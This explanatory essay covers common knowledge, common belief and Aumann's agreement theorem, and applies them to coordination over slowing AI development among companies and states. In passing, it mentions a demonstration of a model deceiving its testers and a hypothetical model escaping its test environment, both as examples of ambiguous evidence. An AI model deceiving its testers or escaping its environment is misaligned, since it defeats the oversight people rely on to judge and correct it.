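# Common knowledge and public disagreement about AI risk

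## What common knowledge is

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to explain how people coordinate, and computer scientists later applied it to networks of machines. It matters to the public argument over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) because people can all know something without being able to count on the others knowing it.

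Suppose three companies rely on the same safety test before they release a new AI model. A government official discovers that the test misses a serious flaw and phones each company's head of safety separately to say so. All three now know about the problem, and each would gladly delay the next release if she could expect her rivals to delay too. But she doesn't know whether they got a call, so she has to plan for the possibility that they still trust the test. If the official had told all three on one conference call, they would have learned the same thing about the test, but each would also have known that the others had heard it and knew that she had.

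The people in the real argument about AI risk fall roughly into three groups. Developers are the companies that build AI models and the people who run and staff those companies. The term refers above all to the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models. Policymakers are the legislators, regulators and officials who decide what rules developers must follow. Researchers study what AI systems can do and how they fail. They work in universities, institutes, government bodies and the AI companies themselves, so many are also developers.

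### Levels of knowing

A fact p is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it, which logicians write as E(p), for "everyone knows p". Members may still not know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Applying E a second time gives E²(p), which means that everyone knows that everyone knows p. A third time gives E³(p), and so on. The fact is common knowledge, written C(p), when every statement in this endless series is true, starting with E(p).

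In 1972, the philosopher Stephen Schiffer wrote an equivalent version of the list, person by person. For any chain of group members, however long, Ann knows that Ben knows that Cara knows (and so on down the chain) that p. Confusingly, Schiffer called this "mutual knowledge", and some older writing does too.

*Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) discusses a classroom game that the philosopher Dan Greco devised to show why two levels of knowledge are not enough. A professor promises each student $10 if they all write down the same US state, other than their own, without communicating. If she first tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, they have an obvious answer. Suppose instead that she whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. Everyone then knows about Maine, but each student thinks no other student does. Now suppose she whispers to each student that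 she is telling everyone about Maine, but that only this student knows she is telling everyone. Everyone then knows that everyone knows, but each student thinks the others all believe they were the only one told. For any given number of levels, a sufficiently complicated whisper seems to produce that many and still fall short of a plain announcement.

Lederman thinks a defender of some finite number could resist this argument. The later whispers are so convoluted that students may not follow them, or may doubt that their classmates will. In experiments Lederman cites, people did about as well as chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. The examples show that one level is too few, and that two probably are as well, but they don't settle whether four levels, if people really had them, would feel exactly like an announcement.

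### Three muddy children

A puzzle about muddy children shows that higher levels of knowledge make a difference. Halpern and Moses (1990) present it for any number of children in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, but three are enough to show how it works.

Ann, Ben and Cara all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." Then he asks, over and over, whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children are observant, truthful and good at reasoning, and they answer at the same time. They all answer no the first two times and yes the third time.

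The father told them something each of them could already see. We can work out what he added by writing 1 for a muddy forehead and 0 for a clean one, in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, so that the truth is 111. Before the father speaks, Ann sees two muddy faces, but for all she knows she is clean herself, which would make it 011. In 011, Ben would see mud only on Cara, and for all he knew it might be 001. In 001, Cara would see no mud, and for all she knew it might be 000. So Ann knows that someone is muddy, and she knows that Ben and Cara know it, but the third level fails because she can't be sure that Ben knows that Cara knows it.

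The announcement repairs that, and the rounds of questions then do the rest:

| What happens | What all the children can now exclude, and why | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The father makes his announcement | 000, because he said so in front of everyone | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| All answer no to the first question | 100, 010 and 001: a lone muddy child would have seen two clean faces and answered yes | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
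| All answer no to the second question | 110, 101 and 011: either of two muddy children would have seen one muddy face, known from the first round that there was more mud than that, and answered yes | 111 |
| The father asks a third time | Nothing is left to exclude, and all answer yes | 111 |

Without the announcement, 000 stays on the list. A lone muddy child could then never tell 100 from 000 and would answer no like everybody else. The first round of answers therefore rules out nothing, and neither does any later round. Halpern and Moses prove this for any number of children. They also note that the father would have achieved nothing by telling each child the same thing privately, without the others noticing, as the official does by making three phone calls.

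The father's announcement gave the children the whole endless list, but they didn't strictly need all of it. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that three muddy children need three levels, ten need ten, and so on.

### Two definitions without an endless list

Common knowledge can be defined in a finite way for the same eight combinations, using the information partitions of the game theorist Robert Aumann. His *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) used the notion to prove a theorem about disagreement. Each person's partition divides the possible states of the world into cells, with two states in the same cell if that person can't tell them apart. Before the father speaks, Ann's cells are {000, 100}, {010, 110}, {001, 101} and {011, 111}. A person knows something in a given state if it is true throughout the cell containing that state. In state 111, Ann's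 cell is {011, 111}. Someone is muddy in both states, so Ann knows that someone is muddy.

A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state that can be reached from the true state by a chain of steps, where each step goes to a state that at least one person can't distinguish from the last. Different steps can depend on different people. Each step matches one "knows that" in the endless list, which is why the two definitions agree. The reachable states form one cell of the meet of the partitions, the finest partition that groups together all states that any one person's partition groups together. Before the announcement, Ann can't distinguish 111 from 011, Ben can't distinguish 011 from 001, and Cara can't distinguish 001 from 000, where nobody is muddy. So 000 can be reached from 111, and "someone is muddy" is not common knowledge. The announcement rules out 000. The other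 seven states can still be reached from one another, and someone is muddy in each of them, so "someone is muddy" becomes common knowledge.

This construction assumes that everyone knows who can see what, which is harmless for children on a lawn. But a regulator who doesn't know which tests a company has run is worse off than Ann, because he can't draw the company's partition.

The remaining standard definition, from the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Jon Barwise, is deliberately self-referential. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. In symbols, C(p) = E(p and C(p)), which makes C(p) a fixed point, meaning that putting it into the right-hand side gives C(p) back. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* uses the same structure for belief. If Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon, each must take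 x to be true, where x is the statement "we both believe that we each expect to meet there at noon, and that x is true." The equation has other solutions. One is a contradiction, which is useless as a definition but satisfies the equation because nobody can know a contradiction, so both sides are false. Barwise therefore took the most inclusive solution, which is equivalent to the endless list under the usual axioms for knowledge.

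### Lewis and public events

None of this explains how people get common knowledge, or how they could hold it in their minds. Clark and Marshall encountered this problem in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, while studying how speakers choose phrases such as "the mess I made". The theory seemed to require a speaker to check an infinite list of facts about what the listener knows, yet people choose such phrases in a few seconds.

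David Lewis had already offered a way out in *Convention* (1969), the book that brought the term into philosophy. Lewis looked for the situation that produces the list. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out the conditions. A fact p is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds such that:

1. everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
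3. A indicates to everyone that p.

"A indicates p to Ann" means that if Ann had reason to believe A, she would thereby have reason to believe p. In the invented case, let A be that the conference call with Dana, Eli and others took place, and let p be that the test misses a flaw. Dana has reason to believe that the call took place, so she has reason to believe that the test misses a flaw. The call also gives her reason to believe that Eli has reason to believe it took place. If she has reason to think that Eli draws the same conclusions from such a call as she does, then she has reason to believe that Eli has reason to believe that the test misses a flaw. Repeating the argument with that conclusion in place of p gives the third level, and further repetition generates the rest of the list from the same three conditions.

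The step depends on Dana and Eli drawing the same conclusions. Lewis wrote of shared "inductive standards and background information" but never properly proved that the step follows. Vromen treats the step as an extra axiom in Lewis's version and builds a logic of reasons to supply what is missing. Most later formal work ignores the matter, as *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) points out, and this omission matters for arguments about AI. Suppose two researchers watch a demonstration in which a model deceives its testers. One takes it as a sign of a deep problem with such models, the other as a sign of a badly built test. They have common knowledge that the demonstration happened but not of what it indicates, and showing it again won't change that.

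Lewis's list also consists of reasons to believe, which people can have without forming the beliefs, so it doesn't require anyone to hold infinitely many beliefs. Dana will think through the first few levels and stop, but she still has reasons to believe the rest. Whether people could hold infinitely many beliefs is disputed. Lederman doesn't see the infinite number as a problem, since for every number n, Lederman believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) is more sceptical of a similar defence by Schiffer, because nobody would readily claim a seventy-sixth level of shared knowledge about anything. That objection seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer Lewis's version as a description of people.

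In Aumann's framework, the counterpart of Lewis's state of affairs is a public event, a concept the economist Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981. A public event cannot happen without everyone in the group knowing that it has happened. This makes it common knowledge, because everyone can work out that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Conversely, any fact that is common knowledge follows from some public event. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives the example of two people sitting together in the evening when the power fails. Both know at once, and each knows that the other knows. If it was already common knowledge between them that the clocks stop when the power does, it is now common knowledge that the clocks have stopped.

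Much of what people call public is not common knowledge. Anyone can read a report on a company's website, but many people won't, and those who do can't see who else has. Two people can gain common knowledge from an email addressed to both of them, but not from the same email sent to each separately, because then neither can see that the other received it.

### Common belief and other neighbours

Philosophers distinguish knowledge from belief mainly by the fact that only true things can be known. The same applies to groups. If everyone believes a claim, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on, but the claim is false, the group has common belief but not common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that the announcement in a version of the children's puzzle has to be true. Suppose that all three foreheads are clean and the father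 says, by mistake, that someone is muddy. Each child sees two clean faces, concludes that the mud must be on her or his own, and answers yes to the first question. The children reason correctly, but their conclusions are false because the announcement was false. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", since "there is no assurance that it will be knowledge". Economists also use a graded version, common p-belief, in which "knows" becomes "believes with probability at least p".

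Much of what developers, policymakers and researchers dispute, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, can't be common knowledge because no one currently knows the answer. But facts such as what a particular test found, or what a particular minister thinks about it, can be common knowledge.

A group can also lack common belief without all its members noticing. Stalnaker shows that when p is not common belief, that fact need not be common belief either. For example, Alice may see that she and Bob have no shared understanding on some point while Bob assumes that they do.

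In ordinary speech, "common knowledge" means something that most people know, which is at best mutual knowledge. Common knowledge also differs from consensus, which is agreement in opinion. If every member of a committee privately favours a licensing rule for AI models but thinks she is the only one, the committee has consensus without common knowledge of it. Two camps that have just debated in public can have common knowledge that they disagree, although Aumann's theorem rules this out for ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities.

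Distributed knowledge lies at the other end of the scale. Halpern and Moses define it as what someone would know if they knew everything each member of a group knows. Suppose a developer knows that her model went through a certain kind of training, and a researcher elsewhere knows that such training always leaves a certain flaw. Together they have distributed knowledge that the model has the flaw, though neither of them knows it. Halpern and Moses call it fact discovery when a group turns distributed knowledge into something its members know, and fact publication when the group makes a fact common knowledge. The official with the telephone completed fact discovery but not fact publication.

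Common ground, in Stalnaker's sense, is what the participants in a conversation accept for the purposes of that conversation, where each also believes that the others accept it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. They needn't believe what they accept. Two people at a party can talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass holds mineral water, as long as each sees the other going along with the description. A panel on AI policy can likewise spend an hour assuming that machines will outthink people by 2030, and afterwards the audience can't tell which panellists believe it.

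## How close to common knowledge people must come to act together

Suppose Dana and Eli, two of the safety heads from the conference call, each decide whether their company will slow down or race. If both slow down, each company gets 4. A company that slows alone gets −6, because it loses customers and staff to its rival. A company that races gets 0 whatever the other does. With these invented payoffs, Dana's choice depends on what she thinks Eli will do.

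Let q be the probability Dana assigns to Eli slowing down. Slowing is then worth 4q − 6(1 − q), or 10q − 6, to her, and racing is worth 0, so she slows only if q is at least 0.6. The same calculation applies to Eli. To estimate q, Dana therefore has to judge how likely Eli is to think there is at least a 0.6 chance that she will slow, which depends on what he thinks she thinks about him. The game has two equilibria, both slowing and both racing, because in either case neither person can gain by changing course alone. Both prefer the first, but each will slow only if confident enough that the other will too. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

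### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle about how much knowledge such confidence requires. In a version with Dana and Eli as the players, their safety test is sound with probability 0.51 and flawed with probability 0.49, the odds used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If the test is flawed, the payoffs are the ones above. If it is sound, slowing down is wasteful and gives a company −6 whatever the other does, while racing still gives 0.

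Only Dana learns which it is. If the test is flawed, her computer emails Eli's, his computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Dana and Eli then see how many messages their own computers have sent, and choose. On average the computers send 100 messages, and each one that arrives adds a level of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Yet both companies race, for the following reasons:

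1. If the test is sound, Dana races. Her computer sends nothing.
2. If Eli receives nothing, either the test is sound (probability 0.51) or it is flawed and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01, or 0.0049). He is more than 99 percent sure that it is sound, so he races.
3. Suppose Dana's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost (0.01) or it arrived and Eli's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at about 0.503. In that case Eli has received nothing and races, by step 2. The chance that he slows is therefore at most 0.497. She needs 0.6, so she races.
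4. Suppose Eli has received one message, confirmed it and heard no more. With probability 0.503 his confirmation got lost, which leaves Dana in the position of step 3, where she races. So he races too.
5. The same sum applies to Dana after two messages, then to Eli after two, and so on without end. Whoever is waiting thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message got lost than that the reply did.

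Making the network more reliable doesn't help. If each message gets lost with probability ε, the chance that a sender who gets no reply has had their own message lost, rather than the reply, is 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half. Both sides slowing is an equilibrium if it is common knowledge that the test is flawed, but not if they have only reached some finite number of levels of knowledge by exchanging messages. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this jump as a sharp discontinuity.

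### Common p-belief

Four months of emails would thus achieve less than one conference call, which is hard to believe of people. This also raises a practical worry, since no real announcement is certain to reach everyone. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) addressed the worry by relaxing a different part of the definition, keeping the endless series but lowering the standard at each level. A fact is common p-belief when each person in the group gives it a probability of at least p, each is also at least that confident that all the others do, and so on.

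This too has a finite version, which *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives alongside the infinite one. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p, which makes it a slightly unreliable public event. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has happened, and whenever that event happens, everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p.

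If the confirmations are switched off, Dana's computer sends one message and Eli's never replies. Dana is 99 percent sure that the message arrived, and if it did, Eli knows that it did. "The message arrived" is therefore 0.99-evident, and since the computer sends a message only if the test is flawed, the flaw is common 0.99-belief once the message arrives. Now both can slow down. Dana expects 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6, or 3.9, from doing so, and Eli, who knows that she has learned of the flaw, expects 4. They can do this with fewer levels of knowledge than after two emails in Rubinstein's game, since Dana doesn't even know that Eli knows. The automatic confirmations had kept them from slowing down, because a missing confirmation gives the person waiting for it a reason to doubt.

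*Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* shows that two players can also coordinate when a neutral mediator informs them both in the same way, as long as messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake.

How much common belief is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose an event happens only when the test is flawed, and is p-evident for a p of at least 0.6. Dana and Eli can then both follow the rule "slow down if I give this event a probability of at least p", and neither will expect to lose by it. If slowing alone meant a loss of 9, they would need a p of about 0.69. If it meant a loss of only 3, they would need about 0.43, and even Rubinstein's emails would be enough. Step 3 would then fail, because a probability of 0.497 would be enough for Dana. But common p-belief only makes joint slowing possible. Both racing is still an equilibrium, so Dana and Eli need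 some reason, such as an agreement, to expect the better equilibrium.

Checking one link at a time cannot establish common p-belief. Dana may be confident that Eli believes in the flaw, and confident that he believes she does, but much less confident that both are true. Morris constructs cases in which every chain of the form "Dana believes that Eli believes that..." almost always holds at a high probability, yet the fact is never common belief at a chosen level above one half.

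### Whether people can have such beliefs

The philosopher Harvey Lederman has criticized this theory in two places. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) discusses the email game and an older puzzle about two generals who must attack together but can only communicate by unreliable messenger. The models predict that people won't coordinate when it would be rational to do so. Lederman attributes this prediction to a hidden assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are all rational. Each step of the email argument uses another level of this common knowledge. For example, Eli must be sure that Dana would race in step 3, which requires him to be sure that she is sure of step 2.

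A modest doubt about how the other person reasons is enough to break the argument. Suppose Dana and Eli each see a 21 percent chance that the other will slow down on hearing of the flaw, without further calculation. In step 4, Eli then sees a 0.497 chance that Dana has received his confirmation, and a 0.503 chance that she hasn't but may slow anyway. If he expects her to slow in the first case, the total chance that she slows is 0.497 + 0.503 × 0.21, or just over 0.6. So he can slow after one message, and Dana can slow after one confirmation. This seems to describe sensible people better than Rubinstein's unravelling does.

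Lederman, in *Uncommon Knowledge*, challenges the traditional view that people have common knowledge, or something close to it, when they look at an object together or have just discussed something openly. Eyesight is inexact, so if a mast looks three metres tall to Ann, then for all she knows it looks slightly shorter to Ben. If it did, then for all he knew it looked shorter still to her. A long enough chain of such steps reaches one metre. So it isn't common knowledge between them that the mast is more than a metre tall, even though neither doubts it at all.

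One of these objections is that any assumption of mutual knowledge may be mistaken. Thomason replies that this is ordinary scepticism about knowledge, which calls for a philosophical remedy rather than a technical one. Lewis's account of common knowledge doesn't require people to have endless thoughts, and common p-belief tolerates some error, which is enough for an announcement that people either hear or miss.

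Seeing the same evidence helps people coordinate less when the question is one of degree. Suppose Dana and Eli watch the same worrying demonstration, and each will slow down if sufficiently alarmed. If Dana is only just alarmed enough to slow down, she should think it about as likely as not that Eli is less alarmed than she is. She then puts the probability that Eli will slow down at about 0.5, but she needs it to be 0.6 to slow down herself. People can therefore coordinate better on a plain fact, such as whether a model escaped from its test environment, than on how frightening the escape was.

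### How people behave in experiments

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from lesser kinds of knowledge. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together. The experimenters varied how the partners learned what joint work would pay. Some learned it privately. Others heard it from a messenger who informed both partners, which gave them shared knowledge of limited depth. The rest heard it over a loudspeaker along with their partner. More participants risked working together in the loudspeaker condition than in either of the others. The researchers concluded that people recognise common knowledge as a distinct state, without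 having to reason through each level of what one person knows about the other's knowledge.

Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025) extends this to money, protest, laughter, blushing and much else. In each case, a conspicuous event takes the place of the theory's endless list. The book also stresses that people often deliberately avoid common knowledge. A policeman may understand that a driver is hinting at a bribe, but both can carry on as if the driver had said nothing.

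Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, found people much less able to tell shared knowledge from common knowledge. In three experiments, 802 participants played a two-person game in which only common knowledge made it safe to coordinate. They tried to coordinate even with the shallowest shared knowledge, despite huge penalties for failure, and found it very hard to accept that common knowledge was anything more. Both sets of results can be right, because a loudspeaker makes people more willing to take a joint risk, but many will take one without it, and some of them will lose. Neither set supports the idea that real people reason themselves into Rubinstein's paralysis. Company directors who assume that their rivals see the danger just as they do seem more likely to make the opposite mistake of taking a joint risk without common knowledge.

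### Whether slowing AI is a coordination problem

Everything so far assumes that Dana would slow down if she were sure that Eli would. Small changes to the payoffs remove that assumption:

| What Dana's company gets | Coordination problem | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It slows alone | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| It races alone | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 | 5 |

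In the prisoner's dilemma, Dana does better by racing whether Eli slows (6 against 4) or races (0 against −6). She will race even if she is certain that he will slow and they have common knowledge of every number in the table. They would both rather slow together than both race, but they need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. In a deadlock, neither wants a joint slowdown.

Public discussion tends to treat the first two games as one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as the "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Employees of those companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Both descriptions fit the coordination problem just as well, since slowing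 alone is a disaster in all three columns. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were confident that the others were slowing.

Opinions differ on that, and most of the debate concerns states rather than companies. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation gives the most growth but the two end up sabotaging each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would be militarily decisive, as advocates of racing suppose, a race for it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the AI, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum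 (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how the answer depends on the stakes. Two states each race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both, and if a pausing state wins there is none. C is the cost of catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what winning requires, their formulas give these results:

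- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. So common knowledge matters in a middle band, whose position depends on guesses nobody can check. If the states are unequal, another possible result is that the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

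*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a similar middle band in its model of two firms. The firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing (holding back so that safety can keep up) are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. The firms care only about profit, which makes the model a demanding test of whether companies would hold back.

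Pacing can survive in this model because the firms keep watching each other. A firm that breaks away gains a lead only until its rival responds. If firms can temporarily hide what they have built, the lead lasts longer and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Risk also changes the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where each round is a deadlock. Once the maximum risk that players can accumulate passes about 13 percent, two players who are always safe do better over the whole race than two who never are, but unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

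So slowing AI could be any of these games, depending on how much risk the players see. Their beliefs about each other's preferences also matter. Suppose Dana has the preferences in the first column but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Eli has those in the second and will race regardless. She will then slow only if she is at least about 86 percent sure that Eli would slow if he shared her preferences. If she thinks the chance that he will race regardless is above 40 percent, she races, and Eli may race because he suspects the same of her.

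### Grace's argument and the answer to it

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that people give up on coordination too quickly. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the AI race (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) also say that AI is a huge risk to humanity. Grace asks whether four people so rich, powerful and clever, if they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, would really fail to win over the others they needed or work out how to verify and enforce it. China's leader would have to agree, but Grace doubts that he is impossible to reach, reason with or influence through incentives.

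Grace's questions are a useful corrective to vague talk of arms races. If five parties each benefit from slowing only when all of them slow, and they decide independently, Dana's threshold of 0.6 requires each party to be about 88 percent sure of each of the other four. People who meet and agree don't decide independently, so the required confidence could be lower at the kind of meeting Grace has in mind.

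The strongest answer to Grace's "if" is that the four may not want a mutual pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a credible agreement with rivals might address that. His other reasons are that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and assurances about what other companies will do don't address those. A chief executive also depends on investors and staff who expect progress, so even one who sincerely wants to stop may not be able to make the company stop.

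This answer is weaker against a slowdown than against a stop. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. The same people can face a coordination problem over pacing but a prisoner's dilemma, or a deadlock, over a full pause. Grace's case is therefore stronger for pacing than for a full pause, provided that the four are sincere and mean roughly the same thing by "pacing".

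Someone still has to move first, but how much they lose if nobody follows can vary. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against careful companies stopping on their own with no plan for what happens if the others race on, since they would throw away a lead they could have used for safety research. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company can pause on the condition that it will resume if nobody follows, and can move its staff to safety and product work in the meantime. Suppose that cuts the loss from slowing alone from 6 to 1. Dana then needs only a 0.2 probability that Eli will follow her. Even if Eli would like to race while she waits, he has some reason to join her, since her pause will end if he doesn't.

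## Why rational people should agree, and what the proof assumes

Experts who have argued about AI for years often know each other's opinions well and still disagree. In 1976 Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot be in that position. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they came across the proof as students, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

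A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking some evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge between them, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

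The proof is short. Let M be the set of states reachable from the true one, in the sense used for the muddy children. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is 0.3, then she would give 0.3 in every state in M. M consists of whole cells of her partition, say A₁, A₂ and so on, so the probability of the event given M is an average of her posteriors in those cells:

P(event | M) = P(A₁ | M) × 0.3 + P(A₂ | M) × 0.3 + … = 0.3

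M also consists of whole cells of Ben's partition, so the same sum with his cells shows that P(event | M) equals his posterior. With a single prior, P(event | M) is a single number, so his posterior must be 0.3 too.

### Talking until the numbers match

Two people who assign different probabilities to an event could reach agreement by telling each other everything they know, but they can also do so by sharing only their probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people share a prior, have finite information partitions, and take turns stating their current probability for the event, revising it after each statement, they arrive at the same probability after finitely many turns.

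Suppose someone draws one of nine balls, numbered 1 to 9 and all equally likely, and Ann and Ben want to know whether it is 3 or 4. It is in fact ball 1. Ann learns only whether the number lies in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it lies in 1–4, lies in 5–8 or is 9. Each knows how the other's information works. Ann has three balls left to consider and gives the event a probability of 1/3. Ben has four and gives it 1/2. They then speak in turn:

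| Statement | What both can now exclude, and why | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9: with any of these she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben says 1/2 | 5 and 6: with either of these he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann says 1/3 again | 4: she would by now have known it was 4, and said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben says 1/3 | Nothing more | 1 to 3 |

Ann never changes her mind, but she changes Ben's by repeating her opinion. Each could already predict the other's opening statement. Ann could work out from her own range that Ben had 1–4 and would say 1/2. Ben could work out that Ann would say 1/3 whether she had 1–3 or 4–6. So before anyone spoke, their opinions differed and were mutual knowledge. They weren't common knowledge, because for all Ben knew the ball was 4, and in that case Ann couldn't have told whether he had 1–4 or 5–8. As with the muddy children, saying aloud what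 both already knew made a difference.

A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the online forum LessWrong contrasts this process with haggling. Ben works out what Ann must have seen to say what she said, rather than meeting her halfway. He can do this only because he knows what she might have seen. Aumann's theorem also depends on this kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem implicitly assumes that the partitions are common knowledge.

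Two rational people can move towards agreement without any visible change in their stated probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that they can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. Their later paper showed that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational dialogue, provided that whenever one person claims certainty, the other immediately agrees. For example, Ann and Ben could both say 1/4, twice each, and then both say 3/4. So if two panellists disagree for an hour and neither changes their stated view, the audience can't conclude from the transcript alone that either is irrational.

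In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. He had suspected that agreement might take so long that the theorem would hardly matter. The two need at most 64 messages to agree within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75 percent, and at most 1,000 to agree within 10 points with a probability of 90 percent. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. This is because a person's probabilities spread out towards 0 and 1 as she learns more, which raises their average square. Each message sent while the two are still too far apart raises that average by more than δε², and it can never exceed 1.

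That result covers the number of messages but not the thinking people must do between them. Aaronson also gives a procedure that people with limited computing power could follow, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is impractical.

Aaronson uses a result by the economist Robin Hanson to illustrate how strange such conversations would be. In his example, Bob tells Alice he thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and she replies that she thinks it is 90 percent. If they are ideal reasoners with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average, though it may turn out to be 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows. People who argue about AI in public rarely expect their opponents' next estimates to match their own on average.

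### Where priors come from

Most criticism of the theorem has been about its assumption of a common prior. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman quotes the economist Stephen Morris, who argues bluntly that people with common priors could never publicly disagree about anything. Since people who seem rational do this all the time, Morris concludes, the assumption must fail.

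Aumann defends the assumption of a common prior by arguing that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this simply restates the assumption. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen have a better argument, which Aaronson summarises. Suppose Ann and Ben have different priors. Something must have made them differ, perhaps their friends or teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so their apparent difference in priors is a difference in later experience. If we keep tracing the causes back, we may reach their genes. But how much should Ann trust an opinion if she would hold the opposite one with different genes? Hanson also asks why she should give her own prior more weight than Ben's. She could start from a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over all the priors she might have had.

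Aaronson isn't persuaded. Five-year-olds at Sunday school are acquiring a prior, not updating a shared prior over possible religions. Nothing in biology, physics or mathematics seems to settle which prior everyone ought to share. One candidate favours whatever a short computer program could produce, but its probabilities depend on the choice of programming language. Ann can also calculate what she would believe if she had Ben's prior without coming to believe it. Still, Aaronson doesn't conclude that all priors are equally rational, because almost any belief could then be justified by choosing a suitable prior.

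Hanson's argument gives people good reason to distrust their own priors, but it doesn't establish which priors they should hold instead. Ann and Ben could both correct for the accidents of their upbringing and still arrive at different priors.

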